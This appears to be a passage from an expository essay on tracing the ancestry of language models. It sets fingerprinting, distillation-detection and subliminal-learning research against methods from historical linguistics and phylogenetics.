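Initializations also leave traces in a model's behaviour. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained language models random sequences of tokens and recorded the next token each model predicted. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an unbiased model would predict each token about 0.002 per cent of the time. One model with 1.2 billion weights predicted its most common token for 6 per cent of the longest sequences. The same design with another seed most often predicted a different token, 10 per cent of the time. The bias was much weaker in a small Llama-style model, where no token reached 0.1 per cent of predictions.

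Li and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the functions that networks apply to their activations, which push the representations of all inputs in a common direction. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, strengthens the effect. The direction depends on the random weights.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, found that training changes these preferences greatly without erasing them. The correlation between a model's preferences before and after training was only about 0.006, but it stayed above the level expected by chance. Their test for a common initialization has four steps:

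1. Give both models the same random inputs.
2. Find the output positions with the lowest average values in each model, and keep those that are on both lists.
3. For each of these positions, measure how far the two models agree on which inputs produce higher values.
4. Compare these correlations with the correlations between two tables of random numbers.

The last step assumes that unrelated models agree no more than random numbers do. Li and colleagues found that this is approximately true, but it does not follow from a symmetry, so the p-value is less secure than those from Zhu's exact tests.

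Tong and colleagues trained four small models on the same text in the same order, from different seeds. Each trained model matched its own initialization at the 0.01 level, and none matched the others they compared it with. They then took one of these models as the base and trained it further on either children's stories or computer code. For comparison, they gave the same further training to a model from a different seed:

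| Further training | Same initialization as the base? | SeedPrints p-value | REEF score | Yoon and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Yes | below 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.759 | 1.000 |
| Stories | No | 0.90 | 0.658 | 0.950 |
| Code | Yes | below 10⁻⁶⁸ | 0.557 | 0.489 |
| Code | No | 0.83 | 0.580 | 0.445 |

REEF gave the unrelated code model a higher score than the related one. Yoon and colleagues' method gave an unrelated model 0.950, above the 0.927 on which they based their conclusion about Pangu. These were small models with similar training, so the comparison doesn't clear Huawei, but it shows that the method can give scores this high to models with no common weights.

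SeedPrints gives weaker results for heavily retrained models. Its p-value for Llama 2 and Code Llama was 0.002, not far from the threshold of 0.01, while Zhu's quicker test put the same pair below 10⁻³⁰⁷. SeedPrints separated derived from independent models almost perfectly on a benchmark of 58 models, but so did Yoon and colleagues' simpler method. The main advantage of SeedPrints is with separate models that have had nearly identical training.

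### Lists of suspects and models without public weights

When an investigator has several possible ancestors to test, the procedure proposed in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) can return a set of likely ones. It gives all the models the same prompts and measures how far each candidate's responses are from the target model's. If the closest candidate is significantly closer than expected, it is added to the set and the test is repeated on the rest. The expected closeness is estimated by shuffling the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt. The procedure stops when no remaining candidate passes the test, so unlike REEF's ranking, it can return an empty set.

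Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough prompts, the set will include all the true ancestors with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. In tests with 50 candidates, two of which were true ancestors, the set included both ancestors 96 per cent of the time. It had 2.1 members on average.

The guarantee limits the chance of missing an ancestor, but not the chance of wrongly identifying an unrelated model as one. The null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally close to the target, which is unlikely to be exactly true even if none of them is an ancestor. One may have had more similar training data, and with enough prompts even a small difference becomes statistically significant. The procedure is therefore better suited to narrowing down a list of candidates than to proving descent.

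Other methods need only a model's answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for unusual mistakes that two models share. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it selects 40 on which the source model consistently chooses the same wrong answer and an unrelated model seldom chooses it. It then puts these questions to the suspect model, with the options in different orders, and counts how often that model chooses the same wrong answers. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the source, its instruct version agreed on 39 of the 40 questions and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B on 10. For 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

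A *stemma* is a family tree of manuscripts. Scholars who draw one up give little weight to a variant that several scribes could easily have introduced independently, and more to a distinctive one that the scribes probably copied. Sober and Steel's formula supports the same weighting, since a rare mistake is a trait with a low p.

Across 770 pairs from 56 models, the method detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated ones. However, the unrelated pairs came from only seven groups of models, and nobody had tried to make the suspect models evade the test. Zhang, Safronov and Martin call their scores evidence rather than definitive proof.

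Tests of behaviour also can't use the order of hidden units to distinguish shared starting weights from similar training. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on the same data behave more alike as training continues, even if they had different initializations. Models may also share mistakes because one learned from the other's answers. The experiment on the Stemma benchmark cannot separate inherited mistakes from any learned from a teacher, because the models labelled as distilled had also started from the weights of their own group's base model.

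## Can a score tell descent from copied outputs or shared training data?

Two models can share mistakes, habits or favourite words without any common weights if one was trained on the other's outputs or both were trained on the same texts. A merged model does inherit weights, but from more parents than a simple family tree allows. In languages, the nearest equivalent to training on another model's outputs is borrowing, to shared training texts a common environment, and to merging mixture, but none of these comparisons is exact.

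### Borrowing, common environments and mixed languages

Distillation resembles borrowing between languages when a developer trains an existing model on another model's answers. The student keeps much of what it inherited from its parent and picks up some of the teacher's behavior. But linguists can often identify loanwords one by one and leave them out of the comparison, as Hall did with the French words in *h*. Distillation changes many weights slightly, so there are no separate borrowed items to exclude.

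The comparison fails altogether if the student starts from random weights and learns everything from the teacher. Children similarly learn a language from what other people say, and linguists call the result descent rather than borrowing. The student is therefore the teacher's descendant by the linguists' standard, although the two models are independent by the standard of Zhu and colleagues' test, which looks for inherited weights.

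Two models trained on the same web pages can pick up the same spellings, set phrases and factual errors, so they may agree even on arbitrary details. In languages, such agreement would be good evidence of a historical connection, because a shared environment has little effect on how words sound. Peoples who live by the same sea need words for the same fish, but those words need not sound alike.

Some languages have more than one parent. Michif, which developed among the Métis of North America, is one example. Its verbs are mostly Cree and its nouns mostly French, so linguists can trace each part to its source. Models can too have more than one parent, but developers often merge them by averaging their weights, which leaves no separate parts to trace. A weight of 3 in the merged model could be the average of 2 and 4, or of 1 and 5.

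Averaging normally works only for models with a common base, because otherwise their hidden units are in different orders. Let θ₀ be the weights of the base, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that fine-tuning made in two of its children. The merged model is then

(θ₀ + δ₁)/2 + (θ₀ + δ₂)/2 = θ₀ + (δ₁ + δ₂)/2.

All of the base model's weights are still present, so a test that compares weights should still detect descent from it. This is closer to a mixture of dialects, which is how Hall saw Proto-Romance, than to Michif.

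### How similar do the same texts make two models?

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) set out to calibrate a similarity score against models with documented histories. They gave each model 250 unfinished sentences and pieces of code, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 most likely next tokens for each. The prompts covered 13 subjects, from common facts to Chinese culture, and they finalized them before comparing any models. For most comparisons, they obtained the predictions by applying the model's output layer to activations from a layer near the end of the network.

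If F_A(p) and F_B(p) are the two models' sets of tokens for prompt p, the score is

S(A, B) = average over all prompts of |F_A(p) ∩ F_B(p)| / |F_A(p) ∪ F_B(p)|.

Two lists of 20 with 13 tokens in common have 27 different tokens between them, so their overlap is 13/27 = 0.48. With 7 in common, the overlap is 7/33 = 0.21. The method compares tokens as strings of text because models divide text into tokens differently.

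Some tokens are likely after almost any prompt, which raises the score of every pair. To estimate this effect, Wu and colleagues compared one model's tokens for one prompt with the other model's tokens for a different prompt. They averaged the results over 200 random mismatches and subtracted that average from the score. This baseline was about 0.09 for pairs with the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and 0.05 for other pairs. Subtracting it does not remove agreement that comes from the content, such as both models answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

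The main comparison used 32 models:

| Documented relationship | Pairs | Score | Score minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes from one model series | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models trained on the same data but with no common weights thus scored at least as high as models that had inherited their weights. But both top rows depend on only three pairs, and the published error margins account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of models. The first row comes from three sizes of Pythia, a series of research models from EleutherAI.

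The second row is also not typical of fine-tuning. It contains three models that DeepSeek retrained for reasoning, whose scores before correction were 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29. It excludes the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.81, the highest of any pair. A score of 0.8 therefore points to inherited weights, while a score of 0.4 could come from inherited weights, training texts or a common developer.

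The effect of shared data is better supported than the order of the top two rows. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia with other models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, this time using the models' final outputs. After correction, Pythia models scored 0.43 with each other, with GPT-NeoX-20B, which came from a separate project of the same group, and with RWKV. RWKV is a recurrent network rather than a transformer (the usual design for language models) and could not have started from Pythia's weights. Cerebras-GPT, which came from another organization and uses another tokenizer, scored 0.35. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15.

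The order of the texts made almost no difference. Pythia models of different sizes scored 0.463 if they had seen the same texts in the same order and 0.462 if they had not.

The similarity also appeared early, with two sizes of Pythia reaching a corrected score of 0.25 after 0.7 per cent of training. At that point, the right answer was among their most likely tokens for only 2 per cent of the factual prompts, so the similarity can't come from both models knowing the facts. They had probably learned the same habits of wording first. The score peaked at 0.43 and ended at 0.34, while similarity to a Qwen model stayed at 0.10 or below.

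Wu and colleagues then tried to identify the parents of five models that DeepSeek had made by training other developers' models, Qwen and Llama, on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. Among 33 candidates, the documented base ranked first once and second four times. In those four cases, the top-ranked model was an instruct version of the same base twice, another R1 distillation once, and a later Qwen model once. When the researchers removed the true base from the list, a relative from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. They recommend the method for narrowing down candidates, not for proving descent.

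Distillation also brought the Llama model's answers closer to DeepSeek's. On the same prompts, the distilled model's most likely answer matched that of DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek had developed R1, 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. But two Qwen3 models that were not among these distillations matched DeepSeek-V3 86 per cent of the time, so the level of agreement alone does not show whether a model was distilled from R1.

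### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

Loanwords appear in the speech from which people borrow them. Distillation can also transfer traits that are not visible in the outputs at all. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. Instruct a model to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
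3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than before, although it was trained only on numbers. The strength of the effect varies widely. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher instructed to love cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat 3 per cent of the time. A student trained with the most restricted form of LoRA, a method that limits how many independent directions the change in each weight matrix can have, did so 87 per cent of the time.

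A student may acquire the topic of its teacher's preference without the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students of a teacher instructed to hate cats named the cat as an animal they loved in 39 per cent of answers, compared with 42 per cent for students of a teacher instructed to love cats and 8 per cent for the original model.

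Cloud and colleagues explained the effect mathematically for models with the same starting weights. In simplified form, suppose that the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in the outputs on the number task. The teacher's outputs then change by JΔ. If the student takes one small step from the same starting weights to reduce the squared difference from those outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive step size. The dot product of the two changes is

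Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, even when the task has nothing to do with the trait. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, its output on the number task is a + b, and a larger a also gives it a stronger liking for owls. The teacher's training raises a by 1, so its output rises by 1. Gradient descent matches this output by raising the student's a and b by 0.5 each, so the student acquires half of the teacher's added liking for owls. A model with a different initialization may use different weights for numbers and owls, in which case matching the teacher's output isn't guaranteed to transfer the liking.

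Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the design formally. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, each network has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to copy the teacher's extra outputs, seeing only artificial inputs such as random noise. It still acquires some of the teacher's ability to recognize digits.

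The mathematical argument covers only one step of training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that in the digit experiment the two directions stayed weakly aligned throughout training, and that this alignment contributed to the transfer.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism for language models. Instructing a model to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its activations. The vector also changes which numbers the model produces, in ways specific to that model. When a student with the same base is trained to imitate those numbers, it learns a similar vector and so acquires a preference for owls. Another model's vector for the same animal affects its numbers differently. Adding OLMo's own vectors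 to its activations made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had produced under the corresponding instructions.

The transfer of abilities may also depend on a shared base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on a more skilled Qwen teacher's answers to general instructions, reaching 59.8 per cent accuracy in the best setting. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers went from 9.8 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

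### Is transfer a sign of kinship?

These results suggest an unusual test of ancestry: give one model a preference, train the other on its numbers, and see whether the preference passes. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, provide the best data for judging it. They varied the initialization and the training data of small Pythia and OLMo models separately. For each student, they measured the probability of naming the target animal and compared it with control students, which had learned from numbers without the preference:

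| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
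| OLMo: different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, though it makes a large difference. If a positive result means that a student scores above every control, the likelihood ratio for "same model" over "both different" is 97/19, or about 5, for Pythia and 86/37, or about 2.3, for OLMo. This is weak evidence. A large gain would be stronger evidence, but one Pythia student gained 61 points despite a different initialization and data order. For OLMo, a shared corpus helped slightly more than a shared initialization.

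Tang, Anand and Paulo found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities rather than its sampled numbers. Transfer also depended on direction, even though a sibling relationship is symmetric. Pythia-160M passed a preference for bears to larger Pythia models but acquired little from them.

A negative result is even less informative. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer even between copies of the same model, Llama 3.1. One group of Qwen students named the wolf 50 per cent of the time under the system prompt used in training but only 13 per cent of the time without it, compared with an original rate of 9 per cent. The paper's conclusion that the effect is an artifact of LoRA goes too far, since Tang, Anand and Paulo produced it without LoRA, and Feng and colleagues found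 that unrestricted fine-tuning mainly needs much more data. A negative result may therefore reflect the training settings, but an investigator who tried many settings until a preference passed would repeat the mistake that Kessler warned about with scoring rules.

Subliminal learning also makes shared traits harder to interpret. If traits pass most easily between related models, one sibling may have learned an unusual trait from the other after they separated, in which case the trait is not evidence about their parent. Linguists have the same problem with borrowing between closely related languages.

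### The order of the training texts

A better way to separate a common corpus from a common training run is to look for something arbitrary about the run. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order in which a model saw its texts. Language models tend to remember later texts slightly better than earlier ones. For a text xᵢ that came at position tᵢ in the original model's training, they calculate the probability that the suspect model assigns to it. The test statistic is

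rank correlation between log p(xᵢ) and tᵢ, over many texts i.

If the original developer shuffled the texts at random, a model independent of that training run should show no correlation with their order, even if it learned from the same texts. This gives exact p-values for the same reason that Zhu's test of hidden units does. Pythia-6.9B-deduped showed a clear correlation with its own training order, while Pythia-6.9B, trained on nearly the same collection in an independent order, showed almost no correlation with that of Pythia-6.9B-deduped.

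The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. It still gave p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models. The descendants included models merged by averaging several fine-tuned versions.

The test also suggests that Pythia-2.8B-deduped was trained on the version of the Pile with duplicates, contrary to its documentation (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Tang, Anand and Paulo also found that models in a related series had the same initial weights, although they were labelled as having different ones. The documented histories that researchers use to calibrate a score can therefore be wrong.

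A positive result still does not strictly prove that the suspect inherited any weights. Pythia models of different sizes saw the same texts in the same order, so one could test positive against another without sharing any weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues also detected a trace of training order in generated text, although one version of their test needed several hundred thousand tokens. A student model trained on enough of this text might acquire the trace too, though it could not learn the order of the original model's hidden units this way.

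### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's models?

In February 2026, Reuters reported on a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training its AI by distilling American models. The accusation against Huawei, by contrast, was about copied weights. Even proof that DeepSeek had started from its own random initialization would not refute OpenAI's accusation.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for the effects of distillation by comparing a suspect with an earlier model from the same developer. They collect answers from each possible teacher and calculate

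score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S,

where ℓ_R and ℓ_S measure how badly the earlier model and the suspect predict the teacher's answers. If the average loss per token is 1.5 for the earlier model and 1.2 for the suspect, the score is 0.3. The teacher with the highest score is the likeliest source. Subtracting the earlier model's loss matters because some teachers' answers are easy for any model to predict.

The method picked the right teacher for all 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for seven real models known to have learned from R1. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method identified R1 in none of the seven cases.

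Deciding whether distillation happened at all was harder. When Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list and set the threshold without it, the method wrongly attributed 5 of the 19 students to other teachers. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, calibrate their test by training some comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers. The test detected all the distilled suspects at a significance level of 0.02, but they tried it with only one teacher and one student design.

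For R1, Rawat and colleagues found OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top of the list. They also looked for the unusually frequent use of special characters seen in o1 and its successor, o3. The corresponding measure was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four student models they had distilled from o1, and 0.94 for R1. R1's value suggests that it was trained on o1's outputs, but it is about 13 times the highest student value, so something else may have contributed, perhaps the much older DeepSeek model they had to use for comparison.

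There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI does not reveal o1's full reasoning, so the method has to use the same kind of material it failed with for R1. QwQ may itself have learned from o1. One member of the group works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research. The method even ranked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ highest among possible teachers of OpenAI's own GPT-OSS, although the only earlier model available for that test was GPT-2 XL, which was unsuitable. The group calls all these results preliminary.

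Records would be better evidence than any score. OpenAI's logs could show whether accounts linked to DeepSeek had requested answers on a large scale, and DeepSeek's training data could show whether it had used them. Long word-for-word matches between the logged answers and the training data would be close to proof, especially if some of those answers had never appeared on the public web. Without the training data, an investigator could test DeepSeek's models for traces of particular questions. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that distilled models assign higher probabilities to the words they generate when answering questions from their distillation data. If DeepSeek's models did this for questions known only from OpenAI's logs, a common corpus would be a much less plausible explanation than it would be for a general resemblance to o1.

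## Why can shared descent be detected when the ancestor cannot be recovered?

Suppose models never learned from each other's outputs or from the same texts, so any resemblance beyond chance had to come from a common ancestor. Even then, it could be easy to show that two models are related but impossible to say much about their ancestor.

### Ten thousand traits

An ancestor has 10,000 independent traits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has two descendants, and in each of them every trait has a 0.4 probability of having flipped.

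The descendants agree on a trait if both kept the ancestor's value or both flipped it. The probability of this is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52,

so they should agree on about 5,200 traits. An unrelated pair should agree on about 5,000, with a standard error of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. The related pair is therefore four standard errors above the chance level, which an unrelated pair would reach about three times in 100,000.

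Reconstructing the ancestor is much less successful. The descendants disagree on 48 per cent of the traits, and since nothing shows which of them has changed, a guess is right half the time. Where they agree, their value is the ancestor's with a probability of 0.36/0.52 = 0.69. The overall accuracy is

0.52 × 0.69 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

Tossing a coin would give 0.50. Copying one descendant alone would also give 0.60, so the second only helps to show which guesses are least reliable.

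There is a single question about relatedness, and all 10,000 traits bear on it. There are 10,000 questions about the ancestor, and only two descendants bear on each. With a million traits, the agreement would be 40 standard errors above chance, but the accuracy would still be 60 per cent. In general, if the probability of a flip is e and there are n traits, the expected agreement is (1 − 2e)²√n standard errors above chance, while the accuracy is 1 − e whatever n is. For 10,000 traits, this gives:

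| Probability of a flip | Traits that agree | Standard errors above chance | Ancestral traits guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 64 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 16 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 4 | 60% |
| 0.45 | 50.5% | 1 | 55% |

In the last row, the relationship is no longer detectable, although the guesses are still slightly better than chance. So detection's advantage over reconstruction depends on having many independent traits to add up. If the 10,000 traits came in 100 groups that always flipped together, there would in effect be only 100 traits, and an agreement of 52 per cent would be just 0.4 standard errors above chance. The activations of a neural network are not independent either, so counting each one as a separate trait overstates the evidence.

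### Three witnesses

A third descendant makes a vote possible. The majority is right if all three descendants kept the ancestor's value or if exactly two did:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

With 101 descendants, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

Linguists have a similar rule. In 1903 Antoine Meillet argued that a word should count as Indo-European if it occurs in three non-neighbouring languages in the family. Chance is unlikely to produce the same word three times, and the distance between the languages makes borrowing less likely.

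In *There's no escaping phylogenetics*, Goldstein rejects both this principle and majority voting because they ignore the family tree. Three languages may have inherited a word from the ancestor of their own branch, which was spoken long after the ancestor of the whole family. If two words for the same meaning each occur in three languages, Meillet's principle assigns both to the family's ancestor. A word that survives in only one language may still be the original. Goldstein also knows of no published reason for requiring three languages.

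Voting has the same weakness. Suppose that five of seven languages have one form and two have another. The form at the start of the simplest history depends on the family tree, and seven languages have 10,395 possible trees. The simplest history starts with the rarer form if the two languages that have it branched off first, one after the other, and with the common form if they branched off last.

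The 98 per cent accuracy of a reconstruction from 101 descendants also depends on the tree, because it assumes that each descendant changed independently. If all 101 came from one intermediate ancestor that had flipped 40 per cent of the traits, even a perfect reconstruction of the intermediate would match the original on only 60 per cent of them. Likewise, a hundred fine-tuned versions of a chat model are good evidence about the chat model, but they are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence about its base model.

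Goldstein instead calculates the probability of an ancestral trait over many possible trees. He uses 100 trees of 94 Indo-European languages to study questions such as whether the ancestor had the word for "and" that became Latin *-que*. He acknowledges that such methods can't reconstruct individual sounds in detail.

Linguists who work by hand can do better than a majority vote because they know which changes are likely. Campbell, for example, reconstructed a *p* in "goat" although *b* was more common among the descendants. Suppose half of an ancestor's consonants are *p* and half are *b*, each *p* has a probability of 0.4 of becoming *b* in each of three descendants, and *b* never changes. A majority vote is then right 82.4 per cent of the time. Choosing *p* whenever at least one descendant has it is right 96.8 per cent of the time, because it fails only when a *p* has changed in all three.

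Regular sound change helps reconstruction even more, because it connects the traits. If French has ʃ for an earlier *k* before *a* in many words, each of these words is evidence about the others. Reconstruction can then pool evidence from the whole vocabulary, much as a significance test pools it across traits. The 10,000 traits are not connected in this way.

### Information that the descendants have lost

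An ancestor can be unrecoverable because its descendants have lost the information about it, or because a similarity score leaves out information they still have. In the example, the flips reduce the accuracy of guessing the ancestor's traits from 100 to 60 per cent, and no method can undo this. But reaching 60 per cent requires a list of the descendants' traits. Someone who knows only that the descendants agree on 5,200 traits doesn't know the value of any of them, and can guess the ancestor's traits no better than by tossing a coin.

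Biologists have studied the first kind of loss in DNA, where each site in a sequence holds one of four letters. Mossel and Steel (2018), in *How much can evolved characters tell us about the tree*, give an upper limit on how well anyone can infer an ancestor's letter. In the simplest model, with n living descendants and an average of s substitutions per site between the ancestor and each of them,

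probability of a correct guess ≤ 1/4 + n · e^(−4s/3),

where e is now the constant 2.718. For 100 species and 10 substitutions, the limit is about 0.2502, hardly better than picking one of the four letters at random. It holds even if the tree and the rates of change are known exactly.

More descendants can compensate for this loss only if change is slow enough. Suppose that every lineage splits in two in each generation, and that each of the two-valued traits flips with probability e on each branch. The number of descendants doubles with every generation, but the squared correlation between a descendant and the founder shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2e)². The outcome depends on the product,

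2(1 − 2e)².

When the product is below 1, which happens when e is more than about 0.146, information about the ancestor is lost faster than the number of descendants grows. For e = 0.4, the product is only 0.08. The mathematician Elchanan Mossel proved in *On the impossibility of reconstructing ancestral data and phylogenies* (2003) that no method can reconstruct the data at the root of a deep tree with a high mutation rate. The paper also shows that the shape of the tree gets harder to recover when the product is below 1, because the number of traits needed for some trees grows at least as a power of the number of descendants.

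According to Sober and Steel's *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2013), information about the past usually decays exponentially and disappears only in the limit of infinite time. In a few special processes it never disappears, for instance when there are no mutations. The order of a network's hidden units is close to this case because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change it, which is why Zhu and colleagues could still link Llemma to Llama 2. But a trait can be excellent evidence of ancestry even if we can learn almost nothing about the ancestor from it. The order of the units, for example, is arbitrary, so knowing it doesn't reveal what the ancestor could do.

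### Information that the score discards

Fine-tuning often changes a model so little that its weights are still a good approximation of its parent's. If we can't describe the parent of such a model from a similarity score, it is because the score leaves out information that the weights contain.

Many different sets of activations get the same CKA score because CKA ignores rotations, uniform rescaling and the order of the units. For 200 inputs, a layer with 4,096 units produces 819,200 activations. CKA uses only the table of dot products between inputs, which has at most 20,100 different values, and it reduces two such tables to a single number.

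The three-input example shows how little a score determines, even when each layer has only one unit. Network A had activations of 1, 2 and 3 for the cat, the dog and the lorry. A network with activations of 1, 3 and 2 has a CKA of 0.25 with A, and so does one with activations of 2, 1 and 3. The dog has the highest activation in the first of these networks and the lowest in the second. From the score and A's activations, nobody could work out the other network's activation for the dog, let alone a common ancestor's.

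Reducing DNA sequences to distances has a similar effect. For ten species, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of letters at each site, and the full data record how often each occurs. *A basic limitation on inferring phylogenies by pairwise sequence comparisons* (Steel, 2008) describes how biologists reduce these data. Comparing the species two at a time leaves 45 tables of 16 frequencies, which shrink to 45 numbers if only the proportion of sites that differ in each pair is kept.

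In a 1988 letter to *Nature*, Steel, Hendy and Penny used a combinatorial argument to quantify the information lost when sequences are converted to distances. They showed that the conversion is far from reversible. Distance methods have nevertheless proved useful and popular, as Bryant (2016) points out in *The problems with distance-based phylogenetic relationships*.

### Which model came first?

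A symmetric score such as CKA also discards the direction of descent, and so does the number of traits on which two descendants agree. All of these histories produce an agreement of 52 per cent:

| History | Flips in A | Flips in B | Best accuracy for the common ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the ancestor of B | 0 | 0.48 | 100% |
| B is the ancestor of A | 0.48 | 0 | 100% |
| Siblings that changed equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
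| Siblings that changed unequally | 0.1 | 0.475 | 90% |

The accuracies assume that we know the history. We have the ancestor in the first row and have lost most of it in the third, but we can't tell from the score which case we are in.

Finding the direction of descent requires asymmetric evidence. Linguists can use sound changes, since *k* often becomes ʃ but the reverse hardly ever happens. For models, release dates help, although a developer could publish a child before its parent. Llama 3.2-3B seems to lack some blocks of Llama 3.1-8B at regular intervals, which is easier to explain if developers cut blocks from the larger model than if they added them to the smaller one. A child may also retain traces of the order of its parent's training texts, while the parent cannot contain traces of the order of the child's later training.

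### What a full table of distances can still show

Scores for many pairs of models contain more information than a score for one pair. Biologists call distances additive if the distance between any two species equals the total length of the branches that connect them on a tree. A complete table of additive distances determines the tree and the length of every branch, but not the position of the root.

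Retzlaff and Stadler (2018), in *Phylogenetics beyond biology*, explain how to check for additivity. Any four items can form two pairs in three ways. Add up the distances within the pairs for each of the three ways. If the distances are additive, the two largest totals are equal, and a smaller third total shows which items belong together. Their own example shows how this can go wrong. The measured distance d levels off as the true distance t grows, according to d = 1 − e^(−t/10):

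| Pairs | Total of true distances | Total of measured distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 0.503 + 0.551 = 1.054 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 8 + 9 = 17 | 0.551 + 0.593 = 1.144 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 14 + 3 = 17 | 0.753 + 0.259 = 1.012 |

The true distances group item 1 with item 2. The measured distances keep the same order from smallest to largest, but they group items 1 and 4, the two that have changed the most. Any similarity score with a fixed minimum must level off at some point, so it could make two heavily retrained models from different parents look like siblings.

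If we know how the measurement distorts the distances, we can reverse the distortion before building the tree. Retzlaff and Stadler also estimated the distortion from simulated data with little noise. But if no correction makes the distances at least roughly additive, they see little hope of interpreting the result as a family tree, even though clustering methods will run on any distances.

Steel found a further problem that remains even with unlimited data. Some sites in DNA change faster than others, and if we don't know how much the rates vary, two different trees can fit the same pairwise comparisons perfectly, each under its own assumption about the rates. A site that changes quickly in rodents probably changes quickly in primates too, but a method that compares only two species at a time cannot use this information. Comparing three sequences at once removes the ambiguity in the model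 that Steel studied.

Roch (2010), in *Towards Extracting All Phylogenetic Information from Matrices of Evolutionary Distances*, gives a more favourable account of distances. He starts by replacing the DNA letters A and G with +1, and C and T with −1. Let σₐᵢ be the value of species a at site i, and w(a) the weight we give that species. The weighted average similarity between two groups of species, A and B, over k sites is then

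(1/k) Σ [Σ w(a)σₐᵢ] × [Σ w(b)σᵦᵢ],

where the outer sum is over the sites and the inner sums are over the species a in A and b in B. Each bracket is a weighted majority vote on the value that the group's ancestor had at that site. Averaging distances therefore amounts to estimating the ancestral sequences and comparing them, even though nobody writes the sequences down.

This makes distances much more powerful than biologists had assumed. If no branch has more than about 22 changed letters per 100 sites, Roch's method needs sequences whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of species. That matches what he conjectures for the best methods that use the full sequences. Above this limit, the deeper branches require much longer sequences. The limit comes from the same balance between loss and growth as Mossel's.

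If every species has equal weight, a closely related subgroup with many members can dominate the result. Roch avoids this by halving a species' weight at each branching between it and the group's ancestor. Campbell similarly counted the agreement of Spanish, Portuguese and French as one piece of evidence.

But adding up the sites loses the evidence about each individual site. The table of distances can be accurate enough to find the right tree without containing any of the ancestor's DNA sequence.

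### Family trees of language models

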